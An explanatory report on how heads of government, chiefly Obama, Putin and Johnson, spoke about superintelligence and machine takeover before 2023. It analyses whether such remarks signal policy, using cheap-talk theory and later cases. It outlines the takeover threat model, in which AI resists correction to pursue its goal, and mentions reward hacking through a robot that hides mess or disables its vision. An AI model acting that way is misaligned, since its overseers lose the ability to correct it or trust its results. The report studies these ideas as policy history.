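# What Heads of Government Said About Superintelligence and Machine Takeover Before 2023

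## Why were leaders being asked about machine takeover, and whose remarks count?

Between 2016 and 2022, a few national leaders spoke publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) that might one day outthink or overpower people. The best-known remarks came from Barack Obama in a 2016 interview with the technology magazine WIRED, Vladimir Putin in a September 2017 address to Russian school pupils, and Boris Johnson in a September 2019 speech to the UN General Assembly. No such AI existed when they spoke. The systems of the time played board games, labelled photographs and transcribed speech. The idea that much more powerful AI might follow, and might be hard to control, reached politicians from outside government, mostly in the two years before Obama's interview.

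### The terms

Specialised AI is built for one kind of task. For example, the software that sorts the photos on a phone by face may do that better than the phone's owner, but it cannot book a holiday.

General AI would be able to do most intellectual tasks that a person can do. Like an office worker, a single system could draft a letter, check a budget and learn to use an unfamiliar program. Obama said "generalized AI"; researchers usually write "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

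The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A superintelligence would have the kind of lead over people in physics, law, persuasion and planning that a pocket calculator already has in long division.

The singularity is a hypothetical point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The idea depends on machines helping to design better machines. Suppose a new model of phone takes two years to develop, and the makers use each model to develop the next in half the time. The second model then takes one year, the third takes six months, and the endless series fits into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. No real product line keeps speeding up like this for long, and people dispute whether AI research could do so even for a while.

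Machine takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will. It would happen on a small scale if a family firm handed its bank accounts, payroll and door locks to one automated manager and then couldn't get them back. A dictator who uses advanced software to rule is a different case because a human is still in charge.

### The worry in outline

The argument for taking takeover seriously does not need a machine that hates people. In outline it goes like this:

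1. People build a system to pursue a goal, and they specify the goal badly. This is easy to do, because so much of what people care about goes without saying.
2. The system is capable enough to make long plans, including plans that its builders never considered.
3. Certain intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system that stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more computers and money will usually achieve more of whatever it aims at. Bostrom's name for these steps is "instrumental goals".
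4. Correction by the builders would interfere with those steps. The plan that best serves the goal as written may therefore include ways of preventing correction.

Bostrom's example is a system whose only goal is to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Because more computing power would help, a capable enough system might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to intervene. The obvious objection is that somebody could switch the system off. The leaders themselves touched on whether that objection defeats the argument.

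The argument depends mostly on its second step. A Go program with a badly specified goal only plays bad Go, so the worry concerns general AI and superintelligence. A leader could accept the argument and still believe, without contradiction, that such machines were a long way off.

Leaders seldom raised machine takeover alone, and it is easy to confuse with the other worries they raised alongside it. In the WIRED conversation, Obama also said that AI could increase inequality and suppress wages, according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* (2016). Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, used a single image of killer robots but spoke at length about household devices that monitor their owners. Putin's concern was rivalry between states. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*,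 quoted his forecast about the country or group that takes the lead, and Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) added his view that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable".

These worries differ from takeover in who is in control. When an employer replaces clerks with software, a ministry reads its citizens' messages, or an army buys better drones than its neighbour's, the technology is doing what its owner wants. The harm comes from the owner's aims or from the effects on everyone else. In a takeover, nobody gets what they wanted, including the owner. The remedies differ too. Governments deal with lost jobs through training and taxes, with surveillance through privacy law, and with military rivalry through diplomacy and arms control. None of these measures makes a very capable system accept correction, so a government can work sincerely on AI for years without addressing the risk of takeover.

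### How the subject reached politics, 2014–2016

Computer scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI before 2014, and the field's main American association had convened a panel on it in 2008–09, but few people outside the field noticed. That changed within a year, beginning in May 2014. With the thriller *Transcendence* in cinemas, the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The article warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". Its signatories were Stephen Hawking, the most famous physicist alive; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

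Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which set out the takeover argument at length, appeared in Britain that July and in the United States in September. It sold very well for a work of academic philosophy, reaching number 17 on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August. The Economist's reviewer found much of it speculative but thought the subject deserved hard thinking even if the prospect seemed remote.

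The book's most effective publicist was Elon Musk, the head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 3 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reported the remark in Defense One, a site about defence policy. Musk went further on 24 October, when he told an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In the same answer he compared AI research to "summoning the demon". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge quoted that phrase, along with his statement that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". The remark about oversight mattered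 more to politicians because it was a request to governments rather than a prediction about machines.

Hawking returned to the subject in a BBC interview that December. He said full AI could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. AFP (2014) compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films, linking a physicist's warning to an image many readers already knew.

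The open letter of January 2015 was much calmer. The Future of Life Institute, a charity Tegmark had co-founded the year before, drafted it and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with more than 70 signatories from AI and AI safety research. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, according to the count that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London; the heads of research at Microsoft and Google; and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, the head of a Seattle research institute, who thought the press was maligning his field with one-sided talk of danger.

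People who disagreed sharply could all sign the letter because it committed them to little. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "takeover", although the attached research document discusses, near its end, the possibility of losing control to a superintelligence. The letter is good evidence that by early 2015 leading researchers regarded making AI reliable as proper scientific work, but it is poor evidence that they expected a takeover, though many readers took it that way.

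The letter still received wide press coverage. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed the BBC, the Financial Times and WIRED among the outlets that covered it, and reported a $10 million gift from Musk to the Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial.

These alarms came from a small circle. Hawking and Tegmark had written the May article together, and Hawking and Musk both advised the Institute that organised the letter. Scientific American traced the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, to Tegmark's initiative, which overstates the link, since Musk's tweet of August 2014 credited Bostrom's book. A politician who read the newspapers in 2015 would have come across one argument from a handful of connected people, repeated by some very famous names. This does not make the argument wrong, but the volume of coverage was a bad guide to how many experts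 shared the fear.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul at Go, a board game that computers had still not mastered long after they mastered chess. Tens of millions of people watched in China alone. AlphaGo won four of the five games. Fortune (2016) reported that the program made a serious mistake early in the last game and that Lee, by then in overtime, still had to resign. DeepMind had not expected so clear a result. It estimated on the blog of its parent company, Google, that a human would have played the program's most celebrated move about once in 10,000 times.

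In the same post, DeepMind played down the wider meaning of the match. It wrote that Google already used similar techniques for specific jobs such as recognising images and speech, but that a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off. AlphaGo was specialised AI, so it was weak evidence about when general AI would arrive. It did show that such a system could find good moves that human experts would not have considered, and a viewer with Bostrom's argument in mind could find that unsettling.

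President Park Geun-hye of South Korea called officials and AI experts to a hurried meeting on the Thursday after the match. According to The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, she promised a new council of about 20 people to direct the country's research strategy. The government also planned to invest roughly $860 million in AI by 2020. Park said an "AlphaGo shock" had taught Koreans the importance of AI "before it is too late", but her measures were about industrial competition. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* made a joke of the plan, and the one critic it cited, an anonymous professor of machine learning, complained that most of the money would go to companies instead of universities.

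Obama's interview was five months later, in August 2016, in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. MIT News recounted that he was guest-editing an issue of WIRED and had chosen to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, moderated and saw the meeting as a chance "to sort through the hope, the hype, and the fear around AI", as quoted in Futurism's *Obama*. The fear was largely the one that Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had made famous, and by the summer of 2016 an interviewer could ask a president about it without seeming eccentric.

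The other leaders came to the subject in different ways. Putin was speaking at an event for the first day of the school year, and the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives an expected online audience of more than a million schoolchildren. Johnson himself chose technology as the theme of his speech to the United Nations.

### Whose remarks count

The remarks that matter are words about advanced AI that a leader spoke in public, while in office, before 2023.

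Remarks must be public because other governments, companies and voters can learn what to expect only from what a leader says publicly. The speaker must be in office because only a serving leader can back a remark with money, law or diplomacy. A former president's reflections are commentary, however well informed. The period ends before 2023 because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and advanced AI became a routine subject for governments the following year. Before then, a leader who mentioned it had usually chosen to do so, even if only by answering a question that could have been brushed aside. Statements by ministers and advisers do not count, nor do official reports, although these are often the best evidence of what a government did after its leader had spoken.

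In this report, a leader is the person who directs a national government, whatever the office is called. Strictly, a head of government runs the cabinet, and in Russia and France that is the prime minister. Dmitry Medvedev held the post when Putin spoke in 2017, and Édouard Philippe held it when Emmanuel Macron gave an interview on AI in 2018. Putin and Macron count as leaders here because they made the decisions. The Russian constitution gives the president the power to set the main lines of domestic and foreign policy. The French president appoints the prime minister and chairs the Council of Ministers, and in practice he directs the government when his supporters hold a majority in parliament, as Macron's did in 2018. Obama was both head of state and head of government, and Johnson was head of government under a monarch. The presidents of Germany and Italy would not qualify, because their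 duties are largely ceremonial.

The main remarks, in order of date:

- **17 March 2016:** Park Geun-hye speaks of the "AlphaGo shock" as she announces new spending on AI.
- **12 October 2016:** WIRED publishes Obama's conversation with Joi Ito about specialised and general AI.
- **1 September 2017:** Putin tells pupils in Yaroslavl that the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world".
- **Later in September 2017:** Putin, on a visit to the internet company Yandex, asks its head when AI will eat us.
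- **March 2018:** Macron discusses AI and France's national strategy in an interview with WIRED.
- **24 September 2019:** Johnson asks the UN General Assembly whether AI will bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators".

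## How can one tell whether a leader's remark signals policy or deflects it?

Obama, Putin and Johnson could each have spoken about AI as they did whether or not their governments planned to act on it, since most of what leaders say commits them to nothing. A listener learns nothing from a remark that leaders without a plan make as often as leaders with one, but if leaders without a plan seldom make it, the remark is good evidence that action will follow.

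### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at one end of a range, where a speaker can lie without direct penalty. At the other end, listeners can verify whatever they hear, so a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. Most political speech falls between the two. A prime minister who misleads parliament about last year's budget, for example, may lose his job. A remark about what machines might do in thirty years is very close to the cheap-talk end, because nobody will be able to check it while the speaker is still in office.

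The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in.

Suppose a government's real commitment to AI safety lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the leader knows it. The public tries to guess it, and the leader wants that guess to be 10 points too high. He cannot credibly announce an exact figure, because he would add 10, listeners would learn to subtract 10, and he would then add 20. He can, however, credibly say "low" if the figure is below 30 and "high" if it is above. Listeners then guess the middle of each band, 15 for "low"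 and 65 for "high". If the figure is exactly 30, he wants them to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so he has no preference between the words. Below 30 he prefers "low" and above 30 he prefers "high", so he never gains by lying. But if he wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, listeners can learn nothing from what he says.

How much a leader's remark reveals about policy depends on how far the leader's interests diverge from the audience's. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can share the whole truth, but a speaker whose gain is always the listener's loss can't say anything informative. Leaders talking to voters about a distant danger are usually somewhere in the middle. They would like to look attentive whatever their plans are, so their general expressions of concern are only weak evidence of what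 they will do.

### Costly signals

A leader's words are more believable when saying them falsely would hurt the leader. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can persuade a rival that it means what it threatens. A leader can sink costs by spending money at the start that he can't recover, as when he mobilises troops. Or he can tie his hands by arranging to face consequences later if he backs down, usually by making a public commitment, because voters at home may punish a leader who breaks his word. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's own hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on American security commitments in the 1950s.

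In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Real governments often break promises, so this is best read as describing an ideal case in which everyone understands the costs. The distinction still applies to AI. A government sinks a cost when it builds and staffs a testing laboratory, while a president ties his hands when he promises on television to open one by March, provided that people remember the promise.

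That proviso mattered before 2023. Few voters would have noticed if a leader had dropped a promise about superintelligence, so audience costs were low and spending was a more reliable sign of policy than a promise.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the kind of remark can matter. In an invented example, 20 of 100 leaders have a plan for dealing with advanced AI, so before any of them speaks, the chance that a given leader has one is 20%.

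| Remark | Leaders with a plan who make it | Leaders without a plan who make it | Chance of a plan, given the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague expression of concern | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 out of 44, or 27% |
| Promise with a date and a budget | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 out of 14, or 71% |

Even leaders who have a plan express vague concern more often than they make a promise with a date and a budget, but vague concern is much weaker evidence of a plan. Leaders with a plan are only one and a half times as likely as other leaders to express it, while they are ten times as likely to make such a promise. If both groups made a remark equally often, hearing it would leave the chance that the leader has a plan at 20%, however alarming or witty the remark was.

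Silence is fairly weak evidence that a leader has no plan. In the example, 86 leaders make no dated promise, but 10 of them have a plan anyway. Hearing no promise therefore lowers the chance of a plan from 20% to about 12%.

### Five markers

Nobody has real percentages for national leaders and AI. What one can do is look for features that a leader without a plan would find awkward to fake:

1. **The remark says what the state will do.** "AI worries me" describes a mood. "We will test these systems before hospitals buy them" describes an act, and people can later see whether it happened.
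2. **It names a body, a date or a sum.** A journalist can come back on the date and ask.
3. **The leader repeats it.** A speechwriter can produce a good line for one evening, but a leader who returns to a subject before different audiences is spending time he could have used on something else. This counts for little alone, since leaders repeat favourite jokes too.
4. **Officials write it into documents.** A strategy, a budget or a regulation gives civil servants work to do after the leader has moved on.
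5. **Something follows that was not already planned.** This is the hardest to establish and tells the most, because it separates a remark that led to action from one that merely advertised it.

All five signs have to concern the subject of the remark. If a president speculates about machines escaping human control and his government then pays for coding lessons in schools, the lessons do not count as a sign of policy on that subject.

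### Deflection and deprioritisation

A leader who does nothing about a risk may have dodged it or decided against acting, and the two deserve different judgements. Suppose a reporter asks a prime minister about an ageing dam above a town. If she jokes that she has already bought wellington boots, she has acknowledged the question but deflected it, without giving a reason that anyone could check. If she answers that engineers expect the dam to last another forty years, that a bridge downstream may fail this winter, and that the government will inspect the dam again in two years, she has deprioritised it. The dam gets no money in either case, but after the second answer, an engineer who thinks the dam has only five years left knows which claim to dispute.

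Giving a danger low priority is a policy, and sometimes a good one, since no government can work on every danger at once. Tone does not show whether a remark signals such a policy or deflects the issue. Leaders can joke before giving a sound reason, or speak very solemnly without giving any.

Remarks that postpone the issue, such as "That is decades away", are the difficult case. The leader is deflecting if he says nothing more, but if he explains why he thinks so or what would make him reconsider, he is giving the issue a low priority.

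### Calling something a threat to survival

A leader can also magnify the danger. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe securitisation, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a nation or another community to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secret decisions or the suspension of rights. It succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. Macron told the French in March 2020 that they were at war with a virus, and for weeks most of them carried signed forms to leave their homes. Had they ignored him, his speech would have been only what the book calls a securitising move.

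The theory describes how a society can come to treat something as an emergency, whether the threat is a deadly virus or an imaginary plot. Wæver in particular thought governments should usually keep problems in ordinary politics, where opponents can question the measures.

One can judge a leader's remark about AI by whether the leader asks for anything. A leader risks little by calling AI a danger to the species without making a request, but one who asks a parliament for emergency powers may be refused and look foolish. A leader can also signal policy through an ordinary budget, without warnings or emergency requests.

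### Rishi Sunak in 2023

Two later cases show how the markers work when there is plenty of evidence. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak said at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he used the word superintelligence. He also told people not to lose sleep over it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, and on 1 and 2 November he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm.

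Sunak's speech meets the first four markers easily. It said what the state would do and named a body. He had been raising the subject since the spring, and his officials published papers on the risks alongside the speech. The fifth marker is less clear. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and his government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce before that, so the speech produced neither. Its new commitment was to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. The Labour government that replaced his in July 2024 kept the institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

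In the same speech, Sunak clearly deprioritised regulation. He declined to rush into it, but he gave a reason, which was that a government can hardly write sensible laws for something it does not yet fully understand. Even if that reason is weak, the institute's work could eventually remove it. He named an extreme danger but did not attempt securitisation, since he asked for no emergency powers and advised calm.

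### The White House accord of 2026

The second case is harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains less than its title suggests. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new term does not refer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

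The accord does touch on control, however. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted its text, which commits each company to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models and ensure that they do not hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Although Trump called the accord "morally binding", it sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

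By the first marker, the accord is a weak signal of government policy, because companies make nearly all the promises in it. The government's part is a remark that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Joe Biden's White House had earlier committed itself further in a similar document. Its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced pledges from seven companies in July 2023 and also promised an executive order and an effort to pass legislation. Biden signed the order that October, but Congress passed no such law.

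The accord is weak on the fifth marker too. According to the Associated Press report in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Defenders could fairly answer that a joint public pledge makes it more embarrassing for any one firm to stop, but that pressure constrains the firms rather than the government.

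Later events were somewhat more encouraging. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described as a task force that would consult groups ranging from churches to AI companies. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported the resulting timetable. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about their board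 committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the January date.

The accord began as little more than talk by the government, but within ten weeks it had a body and several dates. Anyone can check in the new year whether the auditors exist. It is more doubtful that Trump intends to make policy on loss of control. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the December meeting, said that he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control.

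### Where the test can go wrong

A reader who relies on these markers can wrongly credit a remark with plans that came before it. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. The order preceded the September accord, so it would be a mistake to count the vetting scheme as a result of the accord. Searching for documents older than the speech can catch this kind of error, but only if the archive contains them.

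Secrecy causes the opposite mistake. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that federal officials had drawn up a framework for carrying out the June order but had not published it. On 9 September, campaigners were still asking Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders knew to ask because the order was public, but defence ministries and intelligence agencies do not always disclose even that much. An empty public record is evidence that a leader had no plan, but it is weaker evidence when the government does much of its AI work in secret.

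A leader who speaks in his last months in office may be sincere but have no government left to carry out what he said. Little follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of deflection in his case than it would be after a speech in his first year.

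## What did Obama say about general AI in 2016, and what did his administration do?

Barack Obama discussed AI with Joi Ito and Scott Dadich in August 2016, about five months before he left office. When WIRED published the conversation on 12 October, he had a little over three months left, too little time to build much. But his officials had been working on AI since the spring, and on the day the interview appeared they issued a long report that dealt with some of the same questions.

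### The opening answers

Dadich first asked Obama when he had realised that the age of AI had arrived. Obama replied that AI had been "seeping into our lives" unnoticed, partly because popular culture colours how people think about it. Science fiction, he said, is about generalized AI. In these stories, computers grow smarter than people, conclude that people are not much use, and then drug them into contentment or shut them in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. His impression from talking to his top science advisers was that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that", according to Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future*.

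He still found general AI useful to think about, saying that it stretches the imagination and raises issues of choice and free will that matter for specialised AI. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quoted his example of a self-driving car that can spare a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger, a choice somebody has to make in advance.

Obama wanted government to take "a relatively light touch" at first and invest heavily in research. Futurism quoted him as saying that the government would need to be involved "a little bit more" as technologies matured and had to fit into existing regulation. Ito worried mostly about the engineers. SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence and the kinks* (2016) reported his concern that the people who build AI are mostly white men and expect machines to sort out the messy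 parts of politics and society for them.

### What he told his security team

Dadich then raised the worry about an AI takeover, saying that Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom feared AI would outpace people's ability to understand it. He asked how one could protect "humanity at scale". The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, reprinted the exchange.

Obama had probably heard the argument before. He said in the WIRED conversation that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". Fortune (2023) quoted Musk's claim that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with the president to encourage AI regulation instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX. Musk made the claim years later, when it made him look far-sighted. Fortune also noted that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015.

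Obama began his answer with a concern about specialised AI, which he considered more immediate. If a computer can play Go, he said, an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange is "probably within sight". He added that whoever developed one first could bring down the market, or at least make people doubt its integrity.

His second example was an algorithm told to penetrate the nuclear codes and work out how to launch missiles. If that was its only job, and it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". He then described his directive to his national security team: "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile or non-state actors breaking into systems. He thought this was the same kind of work as existing cybersecurity, except that the defenders would have to improve because the attackers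 would.

Both examples are closer to the takeover argument than Obama suggested. The nuclear program pursues a single goal too well, which is close to where Bostrom's argument begins, and Obama specified that it learns by itself. The trading program is arguably closer still, because its owner asked for profit and the crash could be an unwanted side effect of getting it.

The examples stop short of takeover because Obama did not suppose that either program would protect itself or resist being stopped. In the nuclear case, the person who gave the order is to blame. Better defences around missile systems, his remedy, fit that view of the threat. They would help against a hacker and might help against a runaway program, but they would not make any system accept correction from its builders.

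In the directive, Obama ranked takeover below hacking ("as much") without dismissing it, and he made the ranking temporary ("yet"). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a passage in which he suggested what would change it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control.) He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing on the horizon. If people could see it coming over three decades, or five, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out. He allowed that it might never come.

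Ito generally agreed, but said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would first take a dozen or two different breakthroughs, and that one could monitor when those were likely to happen. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", laughed, and added that when you saw it about to happen, you had to yank the electricity out of the wall.

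Ito had explained how people might get a warning, and Obama's joke more or less suggested that they respond by pulling the cord. People disagree about whether anyone could do that in time. The Future of Humanity Institute had written to Obama's own science office about "interruptibility", the problem of building an algorithm that has no incentive to resist when people interfere, and had recommended it as a topic ready for research. Nobody in the room pursued the point. Ito began talking about helping people who want to use AI for good, and Dadich asked whether there was a risk of a new arms race.

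Obama took that question more seriously. He said that international norms, protocols and ways of verifying compliance were in their infancy for cybersecurity generally and AI in particular. He added that it was hard to tell offence from defence in this field, and that mistrust of government made matters worse. Because other countries saw the United States as the leading cyberpower, he thought the country should now offer restraint in return for restraint. He doubted that Russia, China and Iran always shared American values and norms, but he still wanted to raise the issue internationally. Mutual restraint was the closest he came to proposing a policy, and it concerned what states might do to each other.

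Obama also said a good deal about jobs. He told WIRED that most people worried about whether a machine would replace them at work and did not spend much time worrying about the singularity. Earlier in 2016, according to SiliconANGLE, he had warned that many Americans on low hourly wages would lose their jobs to AI.

### The report of 12 October

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. To prepare for the report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops around the country, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One of them, in June, was about safety and control. The office also invited written comments from the public.

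The Council discussed general AI in about a page near the front of the report and in part of a later chapter on research. It called general AI "notional" and saw a "broad chasm" between it and specialised AI, which the Council called narrow AI. It agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades".

The Council also described the fear fairly, including the idea of a singularity and the worst outcome, in which humans lose control of their destiny or become extinct. It noted that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to this scenario, and that many researchers expected helpful, safe assistants instead. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The Council thought it prudent to pay some attention to the possibility of harmful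 superintelligence, but said "these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

This resembles Obama's answer to Dadich, which also put general AI a long way off and present dangers first. That is unsurprising, since Obama had said his impression came from his science advisers.

The word "consensus" was too strong. In a footnote, the Council gave the range of expert opinion on the arrival date as 2030 to centuries away. Later in the report, it cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half the AI researchers who replied thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That is 24 years after 2016, which just about counts as decades. But a person who gives even odds by 2040 must also give some chance to 2030 or 2035, and the statement that general AI "will not be achieved" for decades excludes that chance.

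The companion plan for federal research came out the same day from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate computing research. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* was more careful, saying there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed general AI was decades away.

### Would the right policies be the same either way?

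The Council also argued that the government did not need to settle who was right about superintelligence, because in the near and medium term it should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges.

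An uncertainty can generally be ignored when the same action is best either way. Someone who can't tell whether a strange smell at home is damp or a small gas leak should open the windows in both cases. But if the best actions are only "almost" the same, the difference can matter a lot, since only the gas leak calls for ringing the gas company.

Some of the best evidence for the Council's argument came from the people most worried. The report quotes at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the June workshop and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its makers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or disable its own vision. The takeover argument describes the same problem of a badly specified goal, though nobody fears a cleaning robot. Bostrom's institute proposed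 four research topics to the White House, and *Concrete Problems* also lists two of them, reward hacking and the oversight of systems too busy for people to check constantly. So a government that funded work on safer cleaning robots would also have funded some of the research the institute wanted.

The argument is weaker where the methods for the two problems differ. At the same workshop Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said the most effective protection against unintended outcomes was extensive testing, which means listing the bad things that could happen and writing a test for each. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that this way of thinking would be inadequate for general AI. He wrote that a powerful system might get around its constraints in ways that seem creative to people, so its builders need to search for failures the way a security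 expert searches for break-ins. He accepted that building something to see what happens is useful at present, but he thought it was the wrong way to develop a superintelligent machine and wanted theoretical work to begin early. If Critch was right, the extra policy was long-term safety research, and its budget should have depended on how seriously one took the fear.

The professional societies largely supported the Council. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It also called research on making AI safer and more robust urgent, and asked for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The Council accepted both points, and its 19th recommendation asks professionals to work towards a mature field of that name. The US Chamber of Commerce went further than the Council,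 dismissing rogue AI altogether as a misunderstanding of what AI is.

A few days earlier, Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, had objected to ranking the two dangers. He argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that governments can and should tackle both (Baum, 2016). He added that they might manage neither, because private companies paid so well that few experts went into government.

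### Who was supposed to keep watch?

Obama's suggestion about benchmarks has a direct counterpart in the report. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops and meetings how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching, and the Council sorted the answers into three kinds:

1. **Broader tasks.** A single system gradually handles less and less structured work. The example is a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
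2. **One method for many jobs.** Researchers find a single approach that covers applications which used to need several.
3. **A specific technical breakthrough.** The usual candidate was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly.

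In its tenth recommendation, the Council asked its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to follow progress in the field, brief senior officials regularly, especially on milestones, and revise the list of milestones as experts learned more. In the next two, it asked the government to watch other countries' progress and industry to warn officials when a milestone seemed close. The Council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

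On the long-term question, the administration assigned a subcommittee to watch for milestones and report them. It did not say what anyone should do after such a report, or who would be in charge. The only response suggested was Obama's joke about the power cord.

The milestones were also too loose to trigger any action, because they represented different theories of how general AI would come about and could be reached years apart. By the end of 2022, a single language model could translate between many languages and write verse in several of them, but no robot could clean a house as well as a person, so an official waiting for that milestone would have had nothing to report.

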